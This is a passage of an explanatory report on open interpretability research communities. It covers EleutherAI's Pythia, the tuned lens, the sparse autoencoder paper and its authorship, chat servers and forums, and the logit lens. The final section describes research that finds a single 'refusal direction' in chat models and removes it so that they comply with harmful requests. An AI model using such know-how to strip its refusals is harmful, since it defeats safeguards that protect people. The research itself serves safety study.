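Phang and colleagues give no rule for who becomes an author. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, has explained that volunteers on a project EleutherAI organises can choose to list it as their affiliation on the paper. An EleutherAI affiliation therefore doesn't show that EleutherAI employed the author, which matters when working out who produced the sparse autoencoder paper.

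### Pythia and the tuned lens

Interpretability researchers elsewhere could use two products from 2023. The products' subjects match the names of the two channels, time and depth, but this alone does not prove that they came from those channels.

Pythia is a suite of language models that EleutherAI built for research on how models learn. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all trained on the same data in the same order. EleutherAI publishes this order and, for each model, 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers who find an induction head in a Pythia model can go back through the checkpoints to see when it formed and look up the data the model was training on at the time, which they couldn't do with GPT-2 because they had only the finished weights. They can also check whether a larger Pythia model has the same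 head, knowing that both models learned from the same text.

The training data is useful by itself. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman pointed out that anyone can search the data to find out whether a model has produced something new or is repeating its training data. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model.

The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose, Biderman and colleagues published in 2023, is an improvement on the logit lens. That technique applies the model's final conversion step directly to a middle layer's residual stream, *h*, which works only if the middle layer already represents information in the way the last layer does. In some models it does not, and the early predictions make little sense. Belrose and colleagues trained a small translator for each layer, made up of a grid of numbers *A* and a list of numbers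 *b*, and applied the final step to

*Ah* + *b*

instead of *h*. They left the model itself unchanged and adjusted only *A* and *b*, so that each early prediction came as close as possible to the model's final one. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the results were more reliable than those of the logit lens.

The translator learns from the model's final answers, so it might pick up on a pattern in the middle layer that the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by altering the activations, and found that the directions that mattered to the lens were similar to those that mattered to the model.

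### A replication that grew into a paper

The sparse autoencoder project started with a report from Conjecture. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge were looking for a way to undo superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial activations generated from features they had chosen, and it recovered those features. The method worked less well on activations from a real language model, and Conjecture kept the code private.

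Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs reproduced the experiment on artificial data in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. They published their code so that others could extend it and invited readers to get in touch. About two weeks later, they reported on a real but tiny transformer in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*.

Nobody knows the correct features of a real model, so the researchers needed an indirect test. They trained several autoencoders, each of which learned a list of features called a dictionary, and they varied the dictionary size. A feature that appears in two dictionaries is more likely to be something in the model and less likely to be an accident of training. For each feature, they looked for the most similar one in a larger dictionary, using a measure that equals 1 when two features point in the same direction.

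Most features in a dictionary of 512 had a nearly identical counterpart, but most in a dictionary of 2,048 did not, and their best matches scored around 0.3. Robert Huben, a reader who had written an explainer of the Conjecture report, ran a simulation showing that random directions would score about the same. The larger dictionary still had more features with a close match than the smaller one, so it contained additional features that looked real, along with many that did not.

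The replication also explained why Conjecture's plots showed diagonal bands of good results. Huben's diagram helped trace the bands to a line of code that divided the sparsity penalty by the size of the dictionary. Once Cunningham and Riggs removed the division, the bands became vertical and the same penalty could be used for dictionaries of very different sizes. EleutherAI's organisers hoped open code would lead to small corrections like this.

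By this time the project had a thread on the EleutherAI server, and the post included an invitation to join it and a request for a few thousand dollars to pay for automated tests. The project later produced *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The paper's affiliations and acknowledgements, along with the forum posts, show who its five authors were and what they are known to have done.

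| Author | Affiliation on the paper | Known part in the project | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | EleutherAI, MATS | Replications, automated scoring, work on neurons | MATS |
| Aidan Ewart | EleutherAI, Bristol AI Safety Centre | Experiment on completing names | None listed |
| Logan Riggs | EleutherAI | Replications, study of single features and circuits | Long Term Future Fund |
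| Robert Huben | None | Explainer, simulations, comments on drafts | Open Philanthropy |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research | Original report, advice on the replications | None listed |

Huben and Sharkey both appear in the acknowledgements of the early posts before they appear as authors. The thread made it easier to take part, but at least four of the five were already in contact through LessWrong posts about the Conjecture report. Discord's role in recruiting people is clearer for later work. When Riggs and Ewart listed open problems and named their channel in *Sparse Autoencoders Future Work*, a reader replied that they would like to get involved and would contact the pair there.

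### How the autoencoder finds features

Cunningham and colleagues ran Pythia-70M on ordinary text and saved the residual stream at one layer. This gave them a list of 512 numbers, *x*, for each token. The autoencoder converts *x* into a list of feature activations, *c*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

Each row of the grid *M* is the direction of one feature, and *Mx* measures how closely the activation matches each direction. The list *b* raises or lowers these scores, and ReLU replaces any negative score with zero, so a feature that matches poorly can stay off. The autoencoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its score. *M* can have more rows than *x* has numbers, which leaves room for features in superposition. In the main comparison it had twice as many.

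Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*‖*c*‖₁

Here ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the error in the rebuilt activation, ‖*c*‖₁ is the total of all the feature activations, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty on that total. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features for every token, and none of them would need to be interpretable.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and apostrophes always produced (3, 4). A dictionary with one feature for each number would need 3 of one and 4 of the other, for a total of 7. A dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) would need only that feature, with an activation of 5. Leaving *b* aside, both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the single feature, so training favours giving apostrophes a feature of their own. The team kept every direction at length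 1, because otherwise training could have reduced the penalty by making the directions longer and the feature activations smaller.

One training run took less than an hour on a single GPU, which helps explain how a few people with donated computing could do the work.

### What the team found

A dictionary has too many features to inspect by hand, so the team scored them with a procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads five passages on which a feature is highly active and writes an explanation of what the feature responds to. GPT-3.5 then uses only this explanation to predict how active the feature will be on each token of ten other passages. Five of these come from the passages that activate the feature most, and five are random. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

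The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 had the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'". The explanation for the feature that scored −0.11, about actions that a subject or object performs, was vague and did not help predict the activations.

The team compared 150 learned features with the same number of directions from other sources: random directions, the individual numbers in the residual stream, and two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The learned features scored much higher in the early layers, but ICA did about as well by layer 4, and in the final layer the learned features had almost no advantage. The team suggests that the scoring method may partly explain this, because late features are often easier to understand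 by their effect on the next token than by their response to the current one, and the team gave GPT-4 only what the features responded to.

Cunningham had already found a problem with the score. In an interim post, *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, he noticed that some directions stay active throughout a passage full of numbers. The explanation "numeric values" earns a good score by separating that passage from random ones, even if it cannot predict which tokens within the passage activate the direction most. In the residual stream, the learned features did no better than individual dimensions on the combined score, but they did better on both the highly activating passages and the random passages when he scored these separately. The published comparison still uses the combined score, but the team repeated it with random passages only. Every method scored lower,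 and the learned features remained ahead, mostly in the early layers.

Two other experiments do not depend on GPT-4's explanations. Ewart's experiment used sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, in which the model has to complete a name. The team ran the larger Pythia-410M on such a sentence and on a copy with a different recipient. They then patched features from the copy into the original run, a few at a time, until the model's predictions resembled those for the copy. They needed fewer patches with the learned features than with PCA directions. The advantage disappeared when they trained a dictionary without the sparsity penalty, which is good evidence that sparsity was responsible.

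The remaining experiment examined individual features. One was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it most reduced the model's prediction of "s", which follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives. Other apostrophe features responded in contexts such as "I'll" or "don't". The team picked these examples, so they show that such clean features exist but not how common they are.

The dictionaries also missed a good deal of the information in the activations. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the rebuilt versions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, so this is a large loss in a very small model. Results for the MLPs were mixed. In some dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features were active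 often enough to score.

In its forum announcement, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, the team asked whether it had found all the features and answered "No." It added a preliminary result for the smallest GPT-2, in which perplexity rose by only 2.6 after the team trained the autoencoder partly to preserve the model's predictions. A reader pointed out that the paper cited hardly any academic work on sparse networks and gave several examples of such work. Cunningham admitted to a big hole in his knowledge, and a later version of the paper cites three of the reader's examples.

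### Whose paper was it?

EleutherAI lists the paper on its website. Biderman named the paper among the work that had interested Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, when she described how the institute had obtained a grant from it of $2.6 million over three years for interpretability. A reader objected that people at Apollo Research seemed to have done most of the work and that the paper credited EleutherAI only with computing. Biderman replied that Cunningham had opened a thread in the server's channel for community research projects in June, that the work had moved there, and that three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as their affiliation.

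The paper's listed affiliations support her. Only Sharkey listed Apollo Research, and the three authors who shared the main credit all listed EleutherAI. But the reader was right to ask what the affiliation meant. The idea came from Conjecture, the replication was under way before the thread existed, and the acknowledgements say that other organisations funded the authors. Cunningham presented his interim results as a product of MATS and thanked EleutherAI for computing. MATS has at least as good a claim to the paper as EleutherAI, and neither organisation could claim it alone. EleutherAI provided GPUs, a place to work in public and a model that suited the experiment. The dispute arose because a group with no formal membership cannot say exactly which work is its own.

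The team also presented the paper at academic conferences. It was a workshop poster at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2023, and then appeared at ICLR with the authors in a different order, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

Anthropic was working on the same idea. One of its researchers, Trenton Bricken, had commented on Conjecture's report and replicated its experiment on artificial data. On 4 October 2023, within weeks of the volunteers' paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported extracting interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. EleutherAI's organisers had worried that a richer group might overtake a public project, but the volunteers published first, even though they had shared their code and interim results for months. Cunningham later co-authored *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues,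 2024), which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

### Open autoencoders and cheaper explanations

Anthropic's models were closed, so outsiders could not train autoencoders on them. EleutherAI later made the method available for open models. Riggs and Ewart had promised to release their autoencoders for Pythia. EleutherAI's downloadable collection, *Sparse Autoencoders*, includes autoencoders for two Pythia models and a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. EleutherAI also published a library for training new ones. Its example command trains an autoencoder on every second layer of Llama 3 8B, a model over a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M, and needs a machine with eight GPUs, which is still more than most hobbyists have. As before, EleutherAI invited people to a channel on the server if they wanted to improve the library.

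Explaining the features had been another obstacle. In 2023 Cunningham and Riggs expected to pay around 20 cents for each query to the model that wrote or tested explanations, which is why they asked for money to examine a few hundred features. In 2024 EleutherAI released an automated pipeline and estimated the cost of explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2:

| Method | Estimated total | Cost per feature |
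|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | about $200,000 | about 13 cents |
| New pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | about 0.6 cents |
| New pipeline with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | about 0.09 cents |

The cheapest option cut the cost by a factor of about 150, and EleutherAI reported that the explanations resembled human-written ones. The lower cost lets researchers examine a whole dictionary instead of a sample, though explanations can still be wrong, as the feature that scored −0.11 shows.

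Some of EleutherAI's researchers soon preferred a different tool, the transcoder. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Belrose published "Transcoders beat sparse autoencoders for interpretability". A transcoder also learns a dictionary of features, but it uses them to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the activation it received. Work on autoencoders has continued, including "Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization" (2026), which cites both the transcoder paper and the one by Cunningham and colleagues.

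### The server in 2025 and 2026

EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 monthly active members and more than 150 community researchers, in over 30 countries. It does not define "active", which could mean posting a message or just opening the server, or give the period covered by the researcher count.

EleutherAI doesn't give a total for registered Discord members alongside its activity figures. That total would be larger, but it would be a poor measure of how many people do research, because anyone can join and accounts stay on the list after their owners stop visiting. EleutherAI has 15 staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, so far fewer than 200 people regularly work on its projects.

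The server is less of a place for beginners than when the organisers took pride in how quickly newcomers could join a project. People who want to learn can now apply to the Summer of Open AI Research, a five-week online programme with mentors. Interpretability is also less prominent than it was in 2023. EleutherAI now divides its work into open-source AI, science and safety, and the science category includes research on how models' internal structures develop.

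## What did the open-source Slack and the smaller Discord servers add?

Under its 2023 rules, the EleutherAI server was not meant for beginners' questions or requests for technical support. Two other chat communities were open to them. The Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability workspace on Slack helped people use the field's software, and a new Discord server brought people together for small projects.

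### A help desk for the field's tools

Slack is a chat platform that companies mostly use for internal messages. Like a Discord server, a Slack workspace has channels for different subjects, and newcomers need an invitation to join. Anyone can join the interpretability workspace, because several software projects publish an open invitation link and somebody has kept it working. Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLens*, a stored copy of that library's front page from 2025, has a different link from the 2026 page, but both lead to the same workspace.

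It is unclear who started the Slack workspace or when, because the pages that direct people to it give neither a founder nor a starting date. The earliest clearly dated mention is in MATS's hub for newcomers, which listed the Slack when the programme was advertising application deadlines in November 2023, so the workspace is at least that old.

Nanda wrote TransformerLens because the public tools he found after leaving Anthropic frustrated him, and he wanted people outside the companies to have decent software too. But users also need someone who can explain the software. An Anthropic employee who got stuck on an internal tool could ask the colleague who had built it, and the Slack gave outsiders a similar way to reach the maintainers of public tools.

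Three tools direct their users to the open-source Slack. TransformerLens is the oldest. SAELens is a library for training and loading sparse autoencoders, and Neuronpedia is a website where researchers can look up an autoencoder's features and test them on new text. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* names Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, as the site's full-time developer and invites anyone who wants to help to join the Slack and its #neuronpedia channel. The Slack also had a channel for sparse autoencoders.

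The tools' pages, including Neuronpedia's *Support & Contact*, explain what to post on Slack and what to post elsewhere. Much of the rest goes to GitHub, the site that hosts the code, where anyone can read reported problems ("issues") and the replies.

| Tool | What to bring to Slack | What to take elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Ideas for important new uses, plans for large contributions, finished projects to share | Bugs and concrete questions about the package: GitHub issues |
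| SAELens | Questions about importing an autoencoder made with another library | Good code for importing one: a contribution to the library |
| Neuronpedia | Quick questions and general tips | Specific bugs and long requests: GitHub issues. Collaborations and private matters: email |

The maintainers use Slack for conversation and record most of what other users will need later somewhere more permanent. TransformerLens, for example, used to adjust a model's weights while loading them. Jonah Larson, the library's main maintainer since February 2026, announced a new loader in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026). It leaves the weights alone unless the user asks for the old adjustments. A researcher who moves an old experiment to the new loader may get different activations. Somebody on Slack could tell her which command restores the old behaviour, but Larson also explained it in the announcement,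 so other users can find the answer without asking.

The Slack still seems to be in use. All three tools were directing people there in 2026, which would make little sense if nobody replied. But in his announcement Larson asked for feedback through GitHub issues, calls and a survey, so Slack is not the only way to reach him.

There is no public count of the workspace's members or messages. Anyone who accepts the invitation can read its open channels, but the messages aren't on the open web, so search engines can't find them and papers can't link to them. An outsider therefore can't tell how many people post, how often they get an answer, which collaborations began there or whether anyone caught a mistake in somebody else's experiment. The tools' pages are good evidence of what the maintainers wanted the Slack for but provide very little evidence of what it achieved.

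### A Discord server for small projects

The Discord server began with a shortage of places at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which participants form teams to work on research projects. The camp's most popular project, on how transformers carry out search, was the first choice of 46 people. Many people who wanted to work on interpretability could not get into the camp, and Linda Linsefors, one of its organisers, said that a lack of project proposals was one of the main bottlenecks.

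The server's founder, whom a later funding proposal calls Victor, thought a public server could help. In *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects*, he argued that many projects needed little experience and that anyone with basic computer science skills could learn the rest along the way. Nanda had already published a list of 200 open problems, and there were volunteers, but too few people were proposing projects and forming teams.

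Victor offered to lead the first project, which would study how models trained by algorithm distillation work internally. Algorithm distillation trains a transformer on records of another AI system learning by trial and error. The transformer can then get better at a new task as it sees more attempts, although its weights stay fixed. Volunteers were to sign up in the project's channel, and work would start in a week or two. If hardly anybody else joined the server, it would host only that project.

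A reader asked why this needed a new server, since EleutherAI already had over 22,000 members and an active group of interpretability channels open to everyone. One person replied that somebody had advertised the new server on EleutherAI's. They said the larger server was good for keeping up with AI safety, but organising small projects required "a smaller but more dedicated community". Victor agreed, saying that small interpretability projects did not seem to be happening at EleutherAI. He wanted a place where people could also share learning resources and get advice.

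He was right that the two servers had different purposes, but less clearly right that a small project needed a small server. The sparse autoencoder project was small and did well at EleutherAI, though its researchers had already published replications and knew what they wanted to do next. Victor's server was for someone who had just been turned down by AI Safety Camp and would have had a harder time starting in a channel full of strangers.

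He would consider the server a success if it led to a few projects that would not otherwise have happened, even if people then stopped using it and the teams moved to private chats.

### A reading group that votes

The server's reading group had been running for 22 weeks when an invitation titled *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading group* was posted in September 2023, so it began around late April. Each week somebody shortlisted four or five papers, occasionally on a common theme, and members voted on which to read the following week. The group met online on Wednesdays, usually for an hour.

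Sometimes an author came to answer questions. On 27 September it was Juhan Bae, who co-wrote a paper on influence functions, a method for estimating how much each training example contributed to a language model's output. This approach differs from analyzing circuits, so the group also covered work outside mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense. Beginners who attended could question a researcher directly, which normally requires a university place or a conference ticket.

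The vote probably helped attendance, since people are more likely to turn up for a paper they chose. It also meant that the group read only popular papers, and somebody still had to draw up the shortlist. Neither the invitation nor the group's later web page gives attendance figures.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Reading Group wrote that page itself and makes larger claims there. It says that author participation sets the group apart and that members have formed fruitful partnerships in the group, but it names no partnership or resulting paper. The 2023 invitation is more precise and more believable. It says that authors came "occasionally" and that the group had recently started recording some of its sessions. The group transcribed the recordings with Whisper and made both available, so someone who missed a recorded session could still follow the discussion, which is unusual for a chat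 community.

### Three thousand members

Victor and another organiser, Burny, later asked for money to run the server properly through Manifund, a site where people seek grants for projects. Their proposal is undated but probably from 2026, since Victor had been moderating for three years when they wrote it. The server had over 3,000 members, but the organisers admitted that it "has never been very active for the number of people lurking on it".

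The organisers were asking for a grant, so they had some reason to describe a problem that it would solve. But their admission made the 3,000 members look less impressive, and they knew the server better than anyone. The admission also fits the figures for EleutherAI, which had over 22,000 members in 2023 and more recently reported a little over 200 monthly active ones. These figures are from different years, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

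Victor had wanted a smaller and more committed group than EleutherAI's. His group was smaller, but an open invitation could not make its members committed. That depended on somebody proposing a project, answering questions and chasing volunteers every week, and the organisers did this only occasionally, in their free time.

They proposed to lead projects, run hackathons, keep the reading group going and produce a wiki, a newsletter and explanatory videos. The wiki already existed. The budget had several levels:

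- $500 at the least, mostly for computing.
- $18,000 to $40,000 for part-time work.
- $100,000 to $180,000 for both organisers to work full time for a year.

The organisers also described two ways the plan could fail. People might not want to use the server whatever the organisers did, or it might become busy but attract the wrong people and produce no good research. The second risk matters more for a funder, because that failure would look like success if judged by the number of messages. The number of projects that teams started and finished on the server would be a better measure. According to the proposal, Victor organised projects and hackathons there and has published interpretability papers, but it doesn't connect any paper to the server. The server may well have met his original standard of a few projects that would not otherwise have happened, but there is no list of projects to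 check.

### What happens to the messages

Chat is useful for questions that one knowledgeable person can answer in a minute, such as why a library will not load a certain model. Researchers can also use it to look for teammates before they have anything to publish, and to mention a result while the experiment is still running. All three uses depend on who is reading that day. A week later, the message is buried under newer ones, and anyone who missed it has to guess what words to search for.

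An exchange under the Neuronpedia announcement shows how easily a useful answer stays hidden. A reader wanted to download data about the site's features for some experiments. The reply quoted a message Lin had recently written to someone else, explaining how to get the data for any feature by adding a few words to its web address. Lin had asked that person not to do this 100,000 times in a loop, and offered to send a bulk copy instead. The instructions became public only because the second person asked on a forum. The same reply suggested taking similar questions to the Slack in future, where the answers would help only its members.

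Slack also limits how long messages last on free workspaces. According to Slack's *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces*, members can see only the past 90 days of messages. A workspace can pay to restore older messages until they are a year old, after which Slack permanently deletes them. The company began these deletions on 26 August 2024. The free plan also restricts Slack's built-in calls to two people, so a reading group would have to meet somewhere else.

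It is not public whether the interpretability Slack is on a free or paid plan. If it has always been free, its conversations from 2023 and 2024 are gone, including those from when sparse autoencoders first became popular. Slack lets free workspaces export their data, so an administrator may have saved a copy, but the tools' pages do not link to one.

Losing such messages can matter years later. Biderman could defend EleutherAI's claim to the sparse autoencoder paper by pointing to a thread from June 2023. On a free Slack, that thread would have been due for deletion in August 2024. The paper and the forum posts would have survived, but they contain less evidence of where the daily work took place.

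Future of Coding, a group that discusses new forms of programming, also uses Slack, but it has connected its workspace to Linen, an outside service that lets people browse and search messages from before the cutoff. In *Mc-stan community slack*, a discussion on a forum for users of the statistical software Stan, one member called Slack "terrible for searching/archiving" and added that instant messaging makes it hard not to be sloppy with questions and answers. If that is right, a better archive would not fix the sloppiness.

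People need an invitation to post on a chat server for category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the relations between them, but anyone can read its archive on the web. Ardalan (2025), in *CT for Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked the server's members whether they had considered a category-theoretic reading of a framework from a 2023 preprint. The question has an author, a date, a topic and a link, so another researcher can cite it. Almost anyone can join the interpretability Slack and post, but outsiders cannot read or cite what people write there.

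People may be less willing to share a half-formed idea in a public archive, where it will stay on the web under their name. But they are also unlikely to write up elsewhere the negative results that EleutherAI's organisers were glad to see in chat. If a researcher posts in a free Slack that an idea failed, her colleagues can avoid repeating the experiment, but someone who joins six months later will not see the message and may spend a week on the same idea.

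## How does a finding spread through LessWrong and the Alignment Forum?

A LessWrong post, unlike a Slack message, stays on the open web, where people can still link to it years later. More than 70 forum posts and comments link to the 2020 post that introduced the logit lens, the most recent from July 2026. But whether people notice a post depends on other users' votes, the moderators and the small group who control access to the Alignment Forum.

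### Who can post, and what readers see

Anyone can open a LessWrong account and submit a post. The Alignment Forum runs on the same software and database, but only members can post there without review. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, a guide from 2021 that was still on the site in August 2026, puts the number of members at about 50 to 100. The administrators usually offer membership only once several existing members are excited about a person's work, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

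A post can reach the Alignment Forum in three ways:

- A member posts it there, and a copy appears on LessWrong automatically.
- Somebody else posts it on LessWrong, and a member or administrator promotes it.
- A non-member submits it to the Alignment Forum. It appears on LessWrong straight away, and reviewers accept or reject it within three days. If they reject it, they give at least one sentence of explanation.

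Everything on the Alignment Forum is therefore also on LessWrong, where non-members can comment on it. The two sites keep separate karma scores.

*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a 2021 post, criticized how the forum admitted members. Its writer had co-written a survey that summarized 70 papers on interpretable machine learning. The survey appeared on the Alignment Forum, but the writer could not answer comments there because the moderators had refused the writer membership, after a process the writer found long and opaque. Someone involved in setting up the forum replied that closed membership was nearly the whole point for almost all the researchers they had consulted, who did not want to take part in an open forum because the quality of open forums is usually low.

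The current rules let the author of a promoted post join the discussion of it, so that problem should not recur. Admission still depends on the moderators' judgement. In *how does one get invited to the alignment forum*, a moderator listed the usual routes: writing comments good enough to promote, being known to the moderator from alignment work, or attending certain events. The last two favour people who already have contacts in AI safety. An academic who studies language models but knows nobody in that community would probably have to start with comments.

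On LessWrong, votes largely determine what people see. A vote from a user with a lot of karma counts for more than a newcomer's, and users can cast a stronger vote for a post they especially like, so a score of 257 can come from far fewer than 257 people. The front page favours recent, highly rated posts. A post that gets few votes in its first days soon drops off it, even if a handful of specialists would have valued the post. Moderators can keep a post in view for longer by curating it, which makes it one of the few they recommend to all readers.

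A moderator also has to approve a newcomer's first post. LessWrong's *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* compares the site to a university, which has room for beginners but does not admit everyone. The moderators publish a list of the posts they reject. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that their judgement is fallible, that they often disagree with one another, and that a public list lets other people catch their mistakes.

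LessWrong tightened its rules on text from language models in early 2026. Until then, it had asked authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that this amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on newcomers but very inconsistently on established users. Authors must now put any text that a model wrote or substantially revised in marked blocks that name the model, even if a person edited it afterwards. They can still use a model for research, code or light corrections without marking the result. Software checks posts for unmarked AI text and rejects those that score above a threshold, including posts by established users.

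The moderators want readers to be able to treat a post as its author's testimony. When a researcher writes that a result surprised her, readers can learn what she had expected. They can't reliably infer this if a language model added the phrase while polishing her draft.

Nanda objected to the policy. He dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini model turn it into prose in his own style, and then edits it. As he read the rules, he would have had to label several of his most popular posts as AI-written, including one from December 2025 that announced a new direction for his team at Google DeepMind. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and that their detector had scored them all zero. The EA Forum (2026), a related site for the effective altruism movement, has instead labelled posts automatically since July 2026, based on a detector's score, because authors who had to declare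 their own use of AI declared too much or too little.

The discussion of LessWrong's new policy also raised doubts about curation. The moderators had curated a post on solar storms whose author had used a language model for research. A reader showed the post to an expert and reported that most of its plasma physics was wrong, and a moderator who had just defended the choice began to reconsider it. Curation is therefore a recommendation from a few well-read generalists rather than a technical check.

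### What people post

Interpretability posts are often smaller and less finished than papers. Besides summaries of papers and announcements of tools, the common kinds are:

- **Interim reports**, which describe what a project has found so far. "Progress Report 4: logit lens redux" (April 2022) is an example, evidently from a series.
- **Replications**, in which people repeat an experiment, as Cunningham and Riggs did with Conjecture's sparse autoencoders.
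- **Negative results**, which report that an expected effect did not appear. "No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space" (2023) has its conclusion in the title.
- **Explainers**, which help people follow a difficult paper. One for Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared in June 2024, soon after the paper.
- **Lists of open problems**, such as Nanda's 200 suggestions for newcomers.
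- **Research agendas**, which argue for what the field should do next. "Sparsify" (April 2024) set one out for mechanistic interpretability.

Scores differ greatly between these kinds of post. Among the posts that link to the logit lens, the explainer has 10 points, one instalment of Nanda's list has 13 and "Sparsify" has 97. "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" (August 2023), which attacks the usual reasons for doing this research, has the highest score, 337. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that voters favour arguments about the direction of the field, which any regular reader can follow, over reference material that only practitioners need. Posts with low scores can still be useful, as Nanda's list was when it formed part of the case for starting the Discord server for small projects.

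### The logit lens: a method that stayed a blog post

GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to convert each input token into a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest version) and to convert the final list into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020) asked what would happen if one also used the table on the lists from the middle of the network. The writer had not seen anyone else suggest this.

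Suppose a model has only three words and works with lists of two numbers. Its table represents "Paris" as (2, 1), "Rome" as (2, −1) and "cheese" as (−1, −2). A word's score is the sum of its numbers multiplied by the matching numbers in the model's current list. After "The capital of France is", a middle layer produces the list (1, 0), which gives Paris and Rome 2 points each and cheese −1. The usual conversion into probabilities raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so Paris and Rome get 49% each. At this stage, the scores favor capital cities but don't distinguish between the two. The last layer produces (1, 1), which gives Paris 3 points, Rome 1 and cheese −3, and the probability of Paris rises to 88%.

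nostalgebraist tried the method on GPT-2 as it read the abstract of the paper on GPT-3. After "an aut", the model's early guess was "oreceptor", which would have made "autoreceptor". Later layers changed it to "oregressive", which was correct. After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", but the model finally chose a comma, and the right answer was "billion". In general, the earliest layers gave nonsense or a word of the right grammatical type. By the middle of the network the model usually had a good guess, and the remaining layers refined it.

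After the first layer, the model seemed to discard the words it was reading and work only on its prediction, yet it could still copy a rare word such as "plasma" from earlier in the text. This puzzled nostalgebraist. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested measuring how far each layer was from the input, since the original plots had shown only the distance from the output. Measured this way, the sudden change after the first layer was much smaller, and "plasma" remained easy to detect in later layers. The new plots were added to the post, where nostalgebraist credited both readers.

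Miller and Neo used the logit lens in their 2023 work on the "an" neuron, and a March 2024 forum post applied it to sparse autoencoder features. Academics took it up too. A teaching chapter from the Bau Lab, a university research group, presents the logit lens as the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model and attributes it to "an anonymous blog post". nostalgebraist has not published their own paper on the method, so people who use it cite the blog post.

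The main criticism is that the method does not work on every model. nostalgebraist had explained in the original post why it might fail. Each layer of GPT-2 adds to the residual stream, and training encourages many small changes, so the numbers tend to keep the same meaning from one layer to the next. Another model could do the same computation while rearranging its numbers at every layer, and the output table could not decode them even though all the information was still there. In May 2021 nostalgebraist released new code that tried the lens on more models, including EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, along with a variation that helped a lot with some of them.

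In March 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* confirmed the problem. The logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions on GPT-Neo and BigScience's BLOOM. In one GPT-Neo example, it produced nothing sensible before layer 21. Even where the lens seemed to work, its output was hard to interpret because different layers could represent the same feature differently. This systematic test came more than two years after the forum post that led to it, and in the meantime people had no simple way of knowing which models they could trust the lens on.

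Even in GPT-2, the lens shows a layer's contents only as a guess about the next word, and nostalgebraist warned that activations probably also contain information that does not take this form.

A reader later found that a paper called "BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?" had described essentially the same technique a few months before nostalgebraist's post, for an older kind of language model. The reader asked people to cite that paper as well. People now use the name that the forum post gave the method, even though the idea first appeared in a conventional paper.

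### Refusal: from a forum post to a conference paper

Companies train chat models to decline harmful requests. In the winter of 2023–24, Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and Aaquib Syed, supervised by Nanda in the MATS research programme, tried to find the circuit behind these refusals. They used activation patching, the method Miller and Neo had used to find their neuron, but found only a rough outline of a circuit and learned little from it. They then looked for a single feature and found one. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues announced the result on 27 April 2024 in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*.

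The team ran a model on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the residual stream over each group and subtracted one average from the other. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The groups differ only in the first number, so the direction to test is (4, 0). In a real model, the team computed one candidate direction per layer and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests.

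If this direction controls refusal, a model without it should comply with harmful requests, and a model with extra activation along it should refuse harmless ones. The team tested the first prediction on 100 harmful requests from ten categories, such as fraud and hacking. They checked whether each reply contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and had a separate model judge whether the reply was safe. Both checks are necessary because a model might stop apologising and still say nothing harmful.

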